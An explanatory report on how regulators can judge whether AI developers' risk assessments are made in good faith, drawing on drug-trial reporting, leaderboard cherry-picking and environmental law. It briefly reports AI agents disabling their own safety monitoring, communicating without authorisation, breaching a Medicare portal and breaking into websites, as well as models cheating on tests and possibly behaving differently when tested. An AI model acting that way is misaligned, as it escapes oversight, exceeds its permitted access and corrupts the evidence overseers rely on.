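These concessions probably affected the detail more than the main conclusion, which is unflattering to the industry. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the depth of access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects. However, METR did not write the public report to show whether a particular company had acted in good faith, so a regulator could not use it to judge that.

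Outside testers usually depend on the developer's permission. *Frontier AI auditing*, a proposal for independent audits, found that most outside assessments rely on public information or on limited access under contracts that developers control. Even when the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, they could not query the model involved, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). A regulator with legal powers to demand records and access to models would not have to accept these limits, and a company could not quietly withdraw from its inquiry.

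### Dangerous questions and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything needed to rerun their tests. A realistic biology test may contain instructions that would help someone make a weapon. Published test questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then answer from memory.

These reasons justify limiting who sees the material, but not hiding it from everyone. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, recommends giving the public a general description of a dangerous test and sharing sensitive details only with trusted bodies such as government institutes. It also recommends keeping some questions unpublished so that testers can use them to check whether a model has memorised the rest. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave out hazardous or proprietary details if it shares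 them with an independent body that confirms this in the report. That confirmation is useful only if it specifies what the body checked. A statement that the body ran all 100 questions and the model scored 54 is much stronger than a statement that it has seen the questions.

Trade secrets should be treated similarly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give commercially sensitive details of how they build models only to government, but share information about risks with both government and independent experts. A regulator also needs fewer secrets than a developer might suggest. To recompute Tarn's score, it would need the transcripts and the scoring rules, but not the model's weights or the training methods.

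If the material is too sensitive to send out, the regulator's staff can work on the developer's premises. They could run the test on the developer's computers, read the transcripts and take away only their findings. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising visitors, vetting them, limiting what they take off site, and making them wait before they join a competitor. Outside testers can also limit which of their own staff see sensitive information. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

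Developers can also use secrecy as an excuse to withhold material. A regulator should ask for a specific reason for each item withheld and offer to inspect it on site. If Tarn refuses even that, it probably has some reason other than preventing leaks.

### Retired models and random variation

By the time a regulator has questions, the developer may have replaced the model. A model can also get worse under the same name, for example if the company running it compresses it to save money. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore recommends that testers compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap. It also tells them to keep full logs and record the model version, the company running it, the version of the test code and all the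 settings. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU.

Developers could do the same, and keep a copy of the exact model they tested. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Protecting the copy from thieves would probably cost more than storing it, and the developer would also have to preserve the software that runs it. California requires developers to keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years, but that requirement doesn't cover their models or test logs.

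A developer could also give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each file on the day it publishes its assessment. The fingerprint is a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone edits the file. The regulator could then tell if anyone edited the logs later, but it would still need a rerun to find out whether they were genuine originally.

Even with the same model and settings, two runs rarely produce exactly the same answers. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that answers still vary because of how computers group requests together. Suppose Tarn's model always gets 40 of the 100 questions right, always gets 36 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 24. It will score 52 on average, and about 95% of runs will fall between 47 and 57. If the regulator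 reran the test and got 62, Tarn would need to explain the difference.

The regulator should allow a wider margin if it writes 100 new questions of the same kind, because the score then also depends on which questions it happens to write. In ISED's example, a model that scores 83 out of 100 has a 95% range of 74 to 89. For Tarn's score of 52, the range is about 42 to 62, and a ten-point gap between Tarn's score and the regulator's would not be unusual.

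A developer could exploit this variation by running a test several times and publishing the most favorable score. In Tarn's case, picking the lowest of five runs would typically lower the score by about three points, which would matter only if the score was near a threshold. Ordinary AI development creates a similar temptation, except that developers there want high scores. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) found two developers who said they had released the best of three versions they had trained. Only three of the 198 descriptions in its random sample of adapted models gave results for more than one training run.

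### When a reproducible test is the wrong test

Some results are easy to reproduce but still misleading. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. Anyone who reran that test would probably also have found no difference. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the single-answer format may have been too easy to show o3's improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI's use of the single-answer format is not evidence of bad faith.

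McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet their standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed. Tarn could publish every prompt, setting and transcript from its text-only test and get full marks for many of the criteria, even though the test wouldn't show how the model handles photographs.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the official laboratory emissions test and reduce emissions while it was running, so a laboratory that repeated the test would have got the same clean result. Researchers found the excess pollution by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. An AI model that detects a safety test and behaves differently in ordinary use could likewise get the same reassuring score every time a regulator reran the test.

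## Are unfavourable results reported?

Even if a rerun reproduces every score a developer published, the developer may have withheld others. Tarn's manager hid the score of 81 by lying about it. A developer can also hide an unfavourable score without writing anything false, by running several versions of a test and publishing only the most reassuring result.

Suppose that Tarn's model is dangerous and that Tarn's test is imperfect, so that 30% of the time it clears a dangerous model by giving a score below the threshold. Tarn's staff write five versions of the test, with different questions, prompts and tools, and run them all. The chance that all five catch the danger is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one version clears the model is

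1 - 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

Tarn publishes that version and describes it accurately. Anyone who reran it could well get the same result.

The reader has lost most of the information that the test could have provided. Suppose each version clears a safe model 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time, and the reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If Tarn had planned and run a single test, a reassuring result should make the reader 75% confident that the model is safe. If Tarn ran five versions and published the same sentence about the best result, the reader's confidence should rise only to 55%, because a dangerous model would usually pass at least one of the five.

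The 83% figure assumes that the five versions fail independently. Versions that share a weakness, such as leaving out photographs, tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would usually be between 30% and 83%. Rerunning one fixed test five times helps a developer much less, because the runs differ only by random variation.

Publishing only the worst of the five results would also mislead. If each version wrongly flags a safe model 10% of the time, at least one of the five will do so 41% of the time. That is a good reason for Tarn to publish all five and dispute the outlier, but it doesn't justify leaving out four, particularly as the highest genuine score is the best evidence of what a model can do.

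### What the drug regulator knew and doctors did not

Medicine has unusually good evidence on selective reporting, because researchers have sometimes had a complete set of results to compare with the published ones. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so the company can't later hide the trial from the agency or change what it set out to measure. Doctors, however, mostly rely on the results that appear in journals.

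In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues searched for the published version of each of the 74 trials in the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a later review, gives their counts.

| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

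In published papers, 94% of antidepressant trials appeared to favour the drug, compared with 51% in the FDA's files. The drugs beat placebo in both sets of data, but their advantage looked about a third larger in the journals (0.41 standard deviations on a depression scale, against 0.31 in the FDA's data). Some companies' records were much worse than others'. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that all the trials of fluoxetine (Prozac) were published, while 67% of those of bupropion were not.

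In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Companies published all 15 positive trials as positive and openly reported seven of the 15 others (47%), up from 11% for the older drugs.

The maker of vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, ran seven trials. The two successful trials appeared in journals, but the five failed ones did not. Even if both papers were entirely accurate, a doctor who read them would not know that the drug had failed most of its trials.

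The maker of another drug, desvenlafaxine, did publish two failed trials, but only by pooling them in a single paper. The method used there to account for patients who dropped out differed from the original plan, and this turned two failures into one statistically significant success. The separate results began on the fifth page of the results section. A regulator should check for similar pooling in an AI risk assessment, since a developer could average a worrying score on troubleshooting with four harmless scores on textbook biology and report only the average.

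The results for the newer drugs warrant some caution, because the gap between the journals and the FDA's data disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They also studied only one class of drug, and only how well it worked. However, the evidence that companies left out failed trials comes from counting trials, so it doesn't depend on the choice of doses.

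### Switched outcomes

A company can also publish a trial but change what counts as success. In the 1990s, the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine sponsored Study 329, a trial of the drug involving 275 teenagers. A 2001 journal article on the trial described paroxetine as generally well tolerated and effective. In 2015, Joanna Le Noury and colleagues published a reanalysis in the medical journal *BMJ*, using the trial's original plan and the company's underlying records. They found that paroxetine did no better than placebo on any outcome named in the plan, and that patients taking it had more serious harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

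The 2001 article emphasised outcomes that were not in the plan and grouped some suicidal behaviour under the vague label "emotional lability". A reader needed the plan to notice the new outcomes, but also needed the patient records to see what the label covered.

Study 329 is a notorious case of outcome switching, but the practice was common even in leading journals. In a project called COMPare, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at the University of Oxford checked 67 trials published in five leading medical journals in late 2015. They compared the outcomes each trial team had said it would measure with those it reported. In 58 of the trials, the differences were serious enough that Goldacre's team wrote to the journal asking for a correction, and the journals published 23 of those letters. On average, a trial report contained about five undeclared new outcomes.

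In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared results instead of outcomes for late-stage trials in high-impact journals from 2016 and the first half of 2017. They found at least one discrepancy between the journal and the public register in 74% of the trials. A discrepancy can be trivial, so this figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the teams misled anyone.

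The teams led by Turner, Le Noury and Goldacre all relied on a record made before the results existed. Anyone can compare the trials planned in such a record with those the company reported and ask for the rest, without having to prove that the company had a bad motive or know what the missing results were. If there is no record, readers have to guess how many trials the company ran.

### A register with little enforcement

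In 2007, Congress required the sponsors of many clinical trials to enter them in a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, and generally to post the results there within a year of finishing. Many results are missing, and the law made them easy to count.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and either on time or late for 64%. Compliance had not improved since July 2018, and drug and device companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. DeVito and colleagues thought weak enforcement was the likely cause of the poor compliance.

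More recently, the FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register, compared with 36% in the earlier study. The two groups counted trials differently, so the difference may not be a real improvement. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that even for studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, the average time to post results was longer than the one-year limit.

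The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 for each day its trial results are overdue, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, so a year's delay could cost more than $3.6 million. In practice the agency mostly sends letters. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency cited its discretion in refusing a petition to impose fines, but agreed to publish the preliminary notices. Turner and colleagues estimate that it could have collected over $5 billion in fines.

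On March 30, 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the most recent noncompliance letters went to Duchesnay and Addex in October.

Companies comply much better when they want something from the regulator. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* looked only at trials that companies had used to win approval for psychiatric and neurological drugs. Companies posted results for 10% of these trials before the 2007 law applied and for all 41 afterwards, 32 of them within 30 days of the drug's approval. Only six of the later trials lacked a positive result, and companies published all six, one of them misleadingly. Before the law, they left 10 of 29 such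 trials unpublished and published another seven misleadingly.

The link with approval may not explain the difference, since these were also large companies with staff who handle such paperwork. But a register linked to approval seems a better example for AI regulators than one that nobody enforces. A developer also wants something from a regulator when it brings a model to market. In the EU, it already has to submit a Model Report at that point, and the AI Office could ask for a list of planned tests with it.

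### Twenty-seven private versions

AI developers have already run into the best-of-several problem on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models, although there they want high scores. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Investors, journalists and researchers follow the ranking closely.

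*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that the site let some companies test several private versions of a model at once and publish only the score of the one they chose, without the public ranking showing that they had done so. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten.

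Each version's score depends partly on who happened to vote and what they asked, so whoever picks the highest of many scores tends to pick a lucky one. Singh and colleagues tested this effect by entering two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them in the ranking. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

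LMArena, the company behind the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It also estimated that a company testing 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would vanish as new visitors voted on the released model.

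LMArena has the better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give the result of their simulation as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, and both figures depend on how much they assumed the versions would vary. Several of them also work at Cohere, which, as they acknowledge, competes with the companies they criticise. But LMArena's reply about noise does not answer the criticism, because a company exploits noise when it keeps the highest score and discards the others.

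Two of LMArena's defences don't work for safety tests. LMArena says that fresh votes correct a lucky score, but a risk assessment gets no fresh votes, so a lucky result stays in the document until somebody repeats the test. LMArena also argues that private testing benefits customers by helping companies find and release their best model. Tarn, however, has one model and tests it in five ways, and picking the most reassuring test doesn't make that model safer.

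Singh and colleagues recommended that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many private versions a company can test at once, for example to three. LMArena instead planned to mark a score as "provisional" if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, until 2,000 new votes came in after release. The first remedy is much better for a safety regulator, because readers warned by a label to be careful would still need the other scores to work out how careful to be.

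### What a register of AI tests would contain

Some researchers have proposed that AI testers also commit to a plan in advance. The evaluation cards of Reuel and colleagues record whether the people who built a test published a plan beforehand, with a date that others can verify. The plan should state what the test will measure, what claims it is meant to support, and how its builders will choose or exclude tasks. This mainly commits the people who design a test, so a developer could still run a well-documented public test five ways and publish one result. McCaslin and colleagues found that developers also alter public tests without clearly explaining the changes. This makes the original plan less useful.

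A register for risk assessments would therefore need to cover each use of a test to support a conclusion about a particular model. Tarn's entry for its biology test might look like this.

| Item | What Tarn would enter before testing | What it would make visible |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model, with every feature customers get, does not give a novice significant help with a biological agent | A test that leaves out photographs |
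| Model | The exact version, with a digital fingerprint of its files | A switch to a weaker version |
| Questions | 100 laboratory problems, with a fingerprint of the list | Dropping questions that the model answers well |
| Settings | Web search, photographs, ten attempts per question | Publishing the least revealing of several set-ups |
| Refusals | Repeat the question on a version that does not refuse | Counting refusals as wrong answers |
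| Main result | The share of questions that the model gets right at least once | Reporting a more flattering measure |
| Due date | A score, or a reason for abandoning the test, by June 1 | A test that never officially ends |

The last row matters because some sponsors of drug trials have used that loophole. They left finished trials marked as "ongoing" in the register so that they never had to post results, according to earlier research described in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*.

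The register doesn't have to be public. A detailed plan for testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons could help someone trying to build one, and a list of tests might reveal what a company is about to release. The regulator could keep the entries confidential and publish only the totals, such as "Tarn registered 12 tests and reported nine". Readers would then know that three tests went unreported, and the regulator could find out why.

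### Where a register would fail

The biggest weakness of registering plans in advance is that AI tests are cheap enough to run secretly first. The newer antidepressant trials had a median of about 440 patients, and no company could secretly run one of those, look at the result and then register the plan. Tarn could run its 100 questions on Monday for about the price of a restaurant meal, see a score of 81, change the settings until the score fell to 52, and register those settings on Tuesday as its plan. The record would predate the published result, but it would be worthless because Tarn had already seen the scores when it chose the settings.

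A regulator could make this harder by requiring the developer to log every run of a registered test automatically, including runs made before registration. Staff could still rehearse on similar questions, which the log wouldn't cover. It would be safer for an outside body to write some of the questions and keep them secret until the day of the test, because Tarn can't choose settings to suit questions it hasn't seen.

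Tests also change constantly. Developers produce new versions of a model every few days during training, and testers find broken tools, ambiguous questions and better prompts as they go. If they had to stick to the original plan, they would have to keep faulty tests. METR, for example, changed how it counted GPT-5.4's successes after seeing the transcripts, and got a more accurate answer by excluding those that came from cheating. A sensible rule would let testers change a plan at any time, as long as they recorded the date, the reason and whether they had already seen any results, and reported scores under both the old and new plans. METR did roughly this when it reported GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under different ways of counting the cheating.

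If developers had to register every quick experiment, the register could have thousands of entries, and the regulator would struggle to find the ones that mattered. The regulator could instead require developers to register only the tests they will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and to keep a simple log of the rest. A developer might then describe any test with a bad result as a mere experiment. To check for this, the regulator could sample the log and see whether the experiments left out of the risk assessment had worse results than those included.

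Finally, a plan can be so vague that the developer can't break it. If Tarn registers "biology testing with appropriate tools", any test will fit. The regulator would have to reject such entries on arrival, which takes staff who understand the tests. The law behind the drug register is strict, but nobody had the resources or the will to apply it. Even so, researchers could show that about a third of the results were missing and name the sponsors, whereas no one can make a comparable estimate for AI developers.

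### Eleven months without filters

Until AI has such a register, regulators will have to rely more on the bad news that developers choose to publish. Anthropic's risk report of August 14, 2026 contains a striking example.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and can block them, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It also pays outside contractors, through vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any of the contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and held around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody reviewing those records could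 have noticed the problem.

Anthropic later used another of its models to search the conversations it had kept, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the exercises chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk. It also admitted that its earlier risk report, published in February while the gap was still open, had not considered the contractor platforms. It revised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

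This is fairly strong evidence of honesty. An outsider would have been unlikely to find the gap, the admission contradicted something Anthropic had already published, and the account contains figures an investigator could check against the company's records. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed, which a company concerned only with its image would have had good reason to leave out.

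The August report is weaker evidence of diligence than of honesty. Nobody at Anthropic noticed for eleven months that an important safeguard was off, and the company had published a reassuring rating without looking at a route used by tens of thousands of people whom it had not vetted itself. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the August report was honest but the February assessment was careless.

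A regulator could also ask why the report came out in August when the gap had closed in April. Four months may be a reasonable time to search 133 million exchanges, and Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a schedule. But people outside the company would have needed to know sooner if the gap had still mattered to them.

### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI has gone further in one respect by publishing a series of individual cases. By October 16, 2026, it had described 19 in which its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A running list is more useful to a regulator than occasional disclosures because outsiders can see which problems recur. On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring,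 and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The list has weaknesses as evidence of good faith. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, so they were already months old by October. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Even a complete disclosure does little for the people affected if it comes three months late.

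Some of the delay may begin inside the company. According to a September 2 letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had seen models communicating without authorisation in late May but that nobody had passed on how significant this was. If so, the executives who sign a risk assessment could sincerely believe that there was no bad news. A regulator should therefore ask how an unfavourable result gets from the person who finds it to the person who signs, and trace a few real examples.

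### Bad news depends on looking for it

The number of problems a developer discloses is a poor measure of its honesty, because that number also depends on how hard the developer looked. Suppose Tarn reviews every conversation its agents have and reports 19 incidents, while a rival reviews one in 500 and reports none. The rival may have had more incidents than Tarn and still be truthful in saying that it knows of none.

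A developer's monitoring can cover very little of the activity in which incidents occur. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic reviewed some of its internal traffic in full but only 0.2% of other traffic, and that the cybersecurity incidents behind its higher misalignment rating all happened in the traffic it reviewed at the 0.2% rate. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only after trouble at OpenAI prompted it to recheck its old tests.

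Each disclosure should describe the search behind it, because "We are not aware of any misuse" could mean that nobody looked. Another team could repeat a search reported as "We found 62 conversations that needed a closer look among 133 million exchanges, using this model and this instruction."

A developer can also disclose a great deal and hold back the worst. Zvi thought Anthropic had revealed much that it didn't have to, and took this as a moderately good sign, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". There is some reason to question that assumption. Anthropic had one of its own models, Mythos 5, check a draft against internal documents. According to the model's review, which Anthropic published, the company had removed all details of an incident that was among the most informative about how well its models were aligned, when it could have included a version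 without the sensitive details. The Next Web also notes that a body set up to oversee the company could have demanded an outside review of the report but had not.

An admission is the strongest evidence of good faith when it harms the developer's interests and the problem would have been hard for anyone else to discover. It is much weaker evidence if a journalist was about to publish the same information, or if it lists only minor faults that leave the conclusion unchanged. The regulator can check whether outside pressure may have prompted the disclosure by comparing its date with the date when an outsider first asked about the problem.

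### Punishing the developer that tells

Anthropic's openness brought it bad publicity and political scrutiny. Its account of the classifier gap led to a headline about bioweapon filters, while rivals got no similar headlines because none had published anything comparable about their own safeguards. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) sent a letter demanding the logs and raising the possibility of negligence. In a second letter, the office complained that the company's reply had left questions unanswered.

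Those were fair questions about a serious failure. But lawyers at other companies could conclude that it is better not to look for faults, or not to disclose them. Suppose that disclosing a fault would cost Tarn $10 million in lost contracts, and that a fault it hides has a 10% chance of coming out. Hiding the fault is then cheaper on average unless exposure would cost more than $100 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million barely changes that calculation. Damage to Tarn's reputation might change it more, though Tarn could easily persuade itself that nobody will find out.

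Raising the chance of discovery would help more than a modest increase in the fine. If the chance were 50%, exposure would have to cost only $20 million to make honesty cheaper. Automatic logs, a register of tests and protection for whistleblowers all make discovery more likely. A regulator can also reduce the cost of disclosure, for example by setting lower penalties for developers that disclose promptly and completely.

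Full immunity for developers that confess would go too far, because they would have less reason to keep their filters switched on. The regulator can penalise the two failings separately, with a penalty for carelessness if Tarn's safeguards were off for eleven months and a far heavier one if its staff knew and the next risk assessment omitted the lapse.

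## Was the conclusion settled before the assessment began?

A developer can cover every threat, test thoroughly and report every result, even though it decided months earlier to launch the model whatever the tests found. Its assessment may be accurate, but it can't affect what the developer does. A good-faith assessment comes early enough to change the decision, and the people making the decision are willing to change it in response to the findings.

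An assessment with a fixed conclusion also gives readers less information. With the imperfect test described earlier, a favourable conclusion from an open-minded assessor should raise a reader's confidence in the model's safety from 50% to 75%. An assessor who has already decided on a favourable conclusion will clear any model, so that conclusion should leave the reader's confidence at 50%. If the reader can't tell which sort of assessor Tarn employed, and thinks both equally likely, their confidence should rise to 59%. The test results may still be useful, because a regulator can draw its own conclusion from them.

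### The order of events

A regulator can look for evidence that a developer had decided to launch a model before it began assessing the risks. Wanting to launch isn't a sign of bad faith, because every developer wants to. Much of the evidence of an earlier decision has a date on it. Suppose the regulator obtains Tarn's contracts, drafts and messages and puts them in date order.

| Date | What happened | What Tarn might say |
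|---|---|---|
| January 15 | Tarn promises a bank the new model by June 1, with a $5 million penalty for delay | The bank would have accepted an older model |
| April 2 | An early version scores 49 on the biology test, when the threshold is 50 | It was only a trial run |
| April 9 | Tarn raises the threshold to 70 | Biologists advised that 50 was too cautious |
| April 20 | The press team drafts an announcement that calls the risk low | The sentence was a placeholder |
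| May 11 | The main biology tests begin | |
| May 26 | A biologist objects to the new threshold in writing, and nobody replies | Her manager spoke to her in person |
| May 29 | Tarn finishes its assessment: the score is 52 and the risk is low | |
| June 1 | Tarn launches the model | |

The change of threshold is the most serious entry. Under the old threshold, a score of 52 would have required more safeguards. Tarn changed the threshold a week after learning that the model had nearly reached it. Developers sometimes have good reasons to revise a threshold, and Tarn's explanation would be convincing if the biologists had given their advice in February, in writing, before anyone had seen a score. A regulator can also apply both thresholds to the final result. If the model falls below both, the change did not affect this launch. California gives developers 30 days to publish such changes, so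 the public may not see the reason until the model is already on sale.

The contract with the bank is stronger evidence that Tarn was under pressure than that it had already decided on a conclusion. The regulator should check whether the contract lets Tarn delay without penalty if an assessment finds a serious risk. Such a clause is easy to include, and it suggests that someone at Tarn thought the assessment might find one.

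Office software usually keeps earlier versions of a document, so an investigator may find a draft that says "We judge the risk to be low" but contains no test results. Such a draft is easy to misread, because people often start from last year's document and the sentence may be left over from it. Stronger evidence that the conclusion was already settled would be that it stayed the same when scores came in much worse than staff expected, or that staff removed a worrying passage on the day an executive asked whether the launch was still on schedule.

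The best evidence that the conclusion was not settled in advance is a change the developer made because of the assessment, such as delaying the launch, removing a feature or adding a safeguard. OpenAI's changes to its gpt-oss tests after outside criticism are evidence of this kind, although its 14-day limit partly determined in advance which criticisms could lead to changes. If a model is harmless, though, an honest assessor may have no reason to change anything. The regulator can then ask what result would have stopped the launch, and whether anyone wrote it down before the tests.

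Files that contain no disagreement are also hard to interpret. The evidence may have been clear, or staff may have learned to raise objections only in conversation. The regulator can interview staff, but a written objection is easier to follow up. Tarn's biologist may have been wrong about the threshold, but somebody with the power to delay the launch should still have read and answered her objection.

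### "Good faith objectivity"

American courts have argued since the early 1970s about how strongly an official can favor a project before its environmental assessment becomes a sham. The National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind environmental impact statements, requires agencies to take what courts call a "hard look" at a project's consequences before going ahead, but it doesn't forbid harmful projects. A hard look means examining the consequences seriously while the agency can still act on what it learns.

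One of the first disputes concerned Gillham Dam, on the Cossatot River in Arkansas. The Army Corps of Engineers had begun work in 1963 and was about two-thirds finished when the act took effect in 1970. A judge stopped construction until the Corps had properly assessed the dam's effects. Environmental groups then attacked the new assessment as biased, because the colonel in charge of it had allegedly assured a local chamber of commerce that the dam would be built.

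In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Corps of Engineers* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit rejected a challenge based on the agency's bias. It said the test for complying with the National Environmental Policy Act was "good faith objectivity rather than subjective impartiality". An official with an unshakable belief in a project can meet that test as long as the assessment sets out the facts and the alternatives fairly. The judges assumed that any agency would be biased towards its own project, and thought a full written statement was the remedy because it would put the opposing arguments in front of whoever made the decision.

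The statement had 200 pages, plus 1,500 pages of appendices, and had reportedly cost about $250,000. The Corps had devoted 37 pages to alternatives, including abandoning the dam and preserving the river as a scenic river. The court read the statement and found the disclosure full and accurate.

The *Environmental Defense Fund* test suits AI developers quite well, because no company can employ only people who are indifferent to its products. A message in which Tarn's chief executive says she can't wait to launch is weak evidence of bad faith. The regulator should ask whether a reader of Tarn's assessment would learn the best reasons for thinking the model dangerous.

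The Gillham case also shows the limits of this approach. Much of the $10 million the government had spent on the dam was unrecoverable, and the court accepted that an agency might treat a partly built project differently from a new one. By 1972, the 37 pages on alternatives were unlikely to stop the dam. A developer that first assesses a model after spending a billion dollars on training it has a similar problem, even if its assessors are fair.

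### The agreement to hunt whales

The courts were stricter when an agency had signed a contract before it began its assessment. The Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington state, kept the right to hunt whales in an 1855 treaty. They stopped hunting in the 1920s, when commercial whaling had nearly wiped out the gray whale. The whales recovered, and the US government took them off its endangered list in 1994. The tribe then asked the government to help it get a quota of up to five whales a year from the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling.

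According to the Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), an official at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) emailed colleagues in January 1996 that the agencies had agreed to support the Makah tribe. In March NOAA signed an agreement to propose the whaling quota and to help manage the hunt. It made the proposal in June and then withdrew it for lack of votes, all before anyone had begun an environmental assessment.

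A year later, a lawyer for two conservation groups complained. NOAA replied in July 1997 that it would prepare an assessment, and it published a draft 28 days later. On October 13 it signed a new agreement with the tribe. On October 17 it issued the final assessment, which found no significant effect on the environment, and the commission's annual meeting opened the next day.

In the assessment, NOAA said it was deciding whether to support the tribe. The court called this "somewhat disingenuous", because NOAA had promised its support 19 months earlier. NOAA had also written that any sign it was withdrawing support would probably plunge the tribe into a difficult controversy with the United States. The judges thought this strongly suggested that the officials were predisposed to find no significant effect.

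The court held that NOAA had broken the law by making an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources" before it considered the environmental effects. NOAA had not made its promise conditional on the result of an assessment, though it could have, so it might have had to break its contract if the assessment had found serious effects. The court stressed that an agency may still have a preferred plan, and even announce one, before it finishes its assessment.

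Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented, and his objections apply just as well to AI. He pointed out that his colleagues had found nothing wrong with the assessment itself, which ran to 200 single-spaced pages with its appendix and the finding. They had shown only that NOAA "knew the answer it wanted before it asked the question", which he thought was true of most agencies. He warned that if courts punished written signs of a preference, officials would stop writing them down and would choose authors who could be relied on to reach the conclusion they wanted. He also thought the commitment was reversible, because NOAA still had to issue regulations before anyone could hunt a whale. In his view, assessing the hunt before the commission had approved a quota would have been premature.

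Kleinfeld is right that dates alone can't show that an assessment is wrong. But a reader can't always detect a slanted assessment from its text. Assessors who need a particular answer can make many small judgements in its favour, each defensible, and the order of events may be the only sign that they needed it. A regulator can therefore treat an early commitment as a reason to read the assessment more sceptically and check more of its results.

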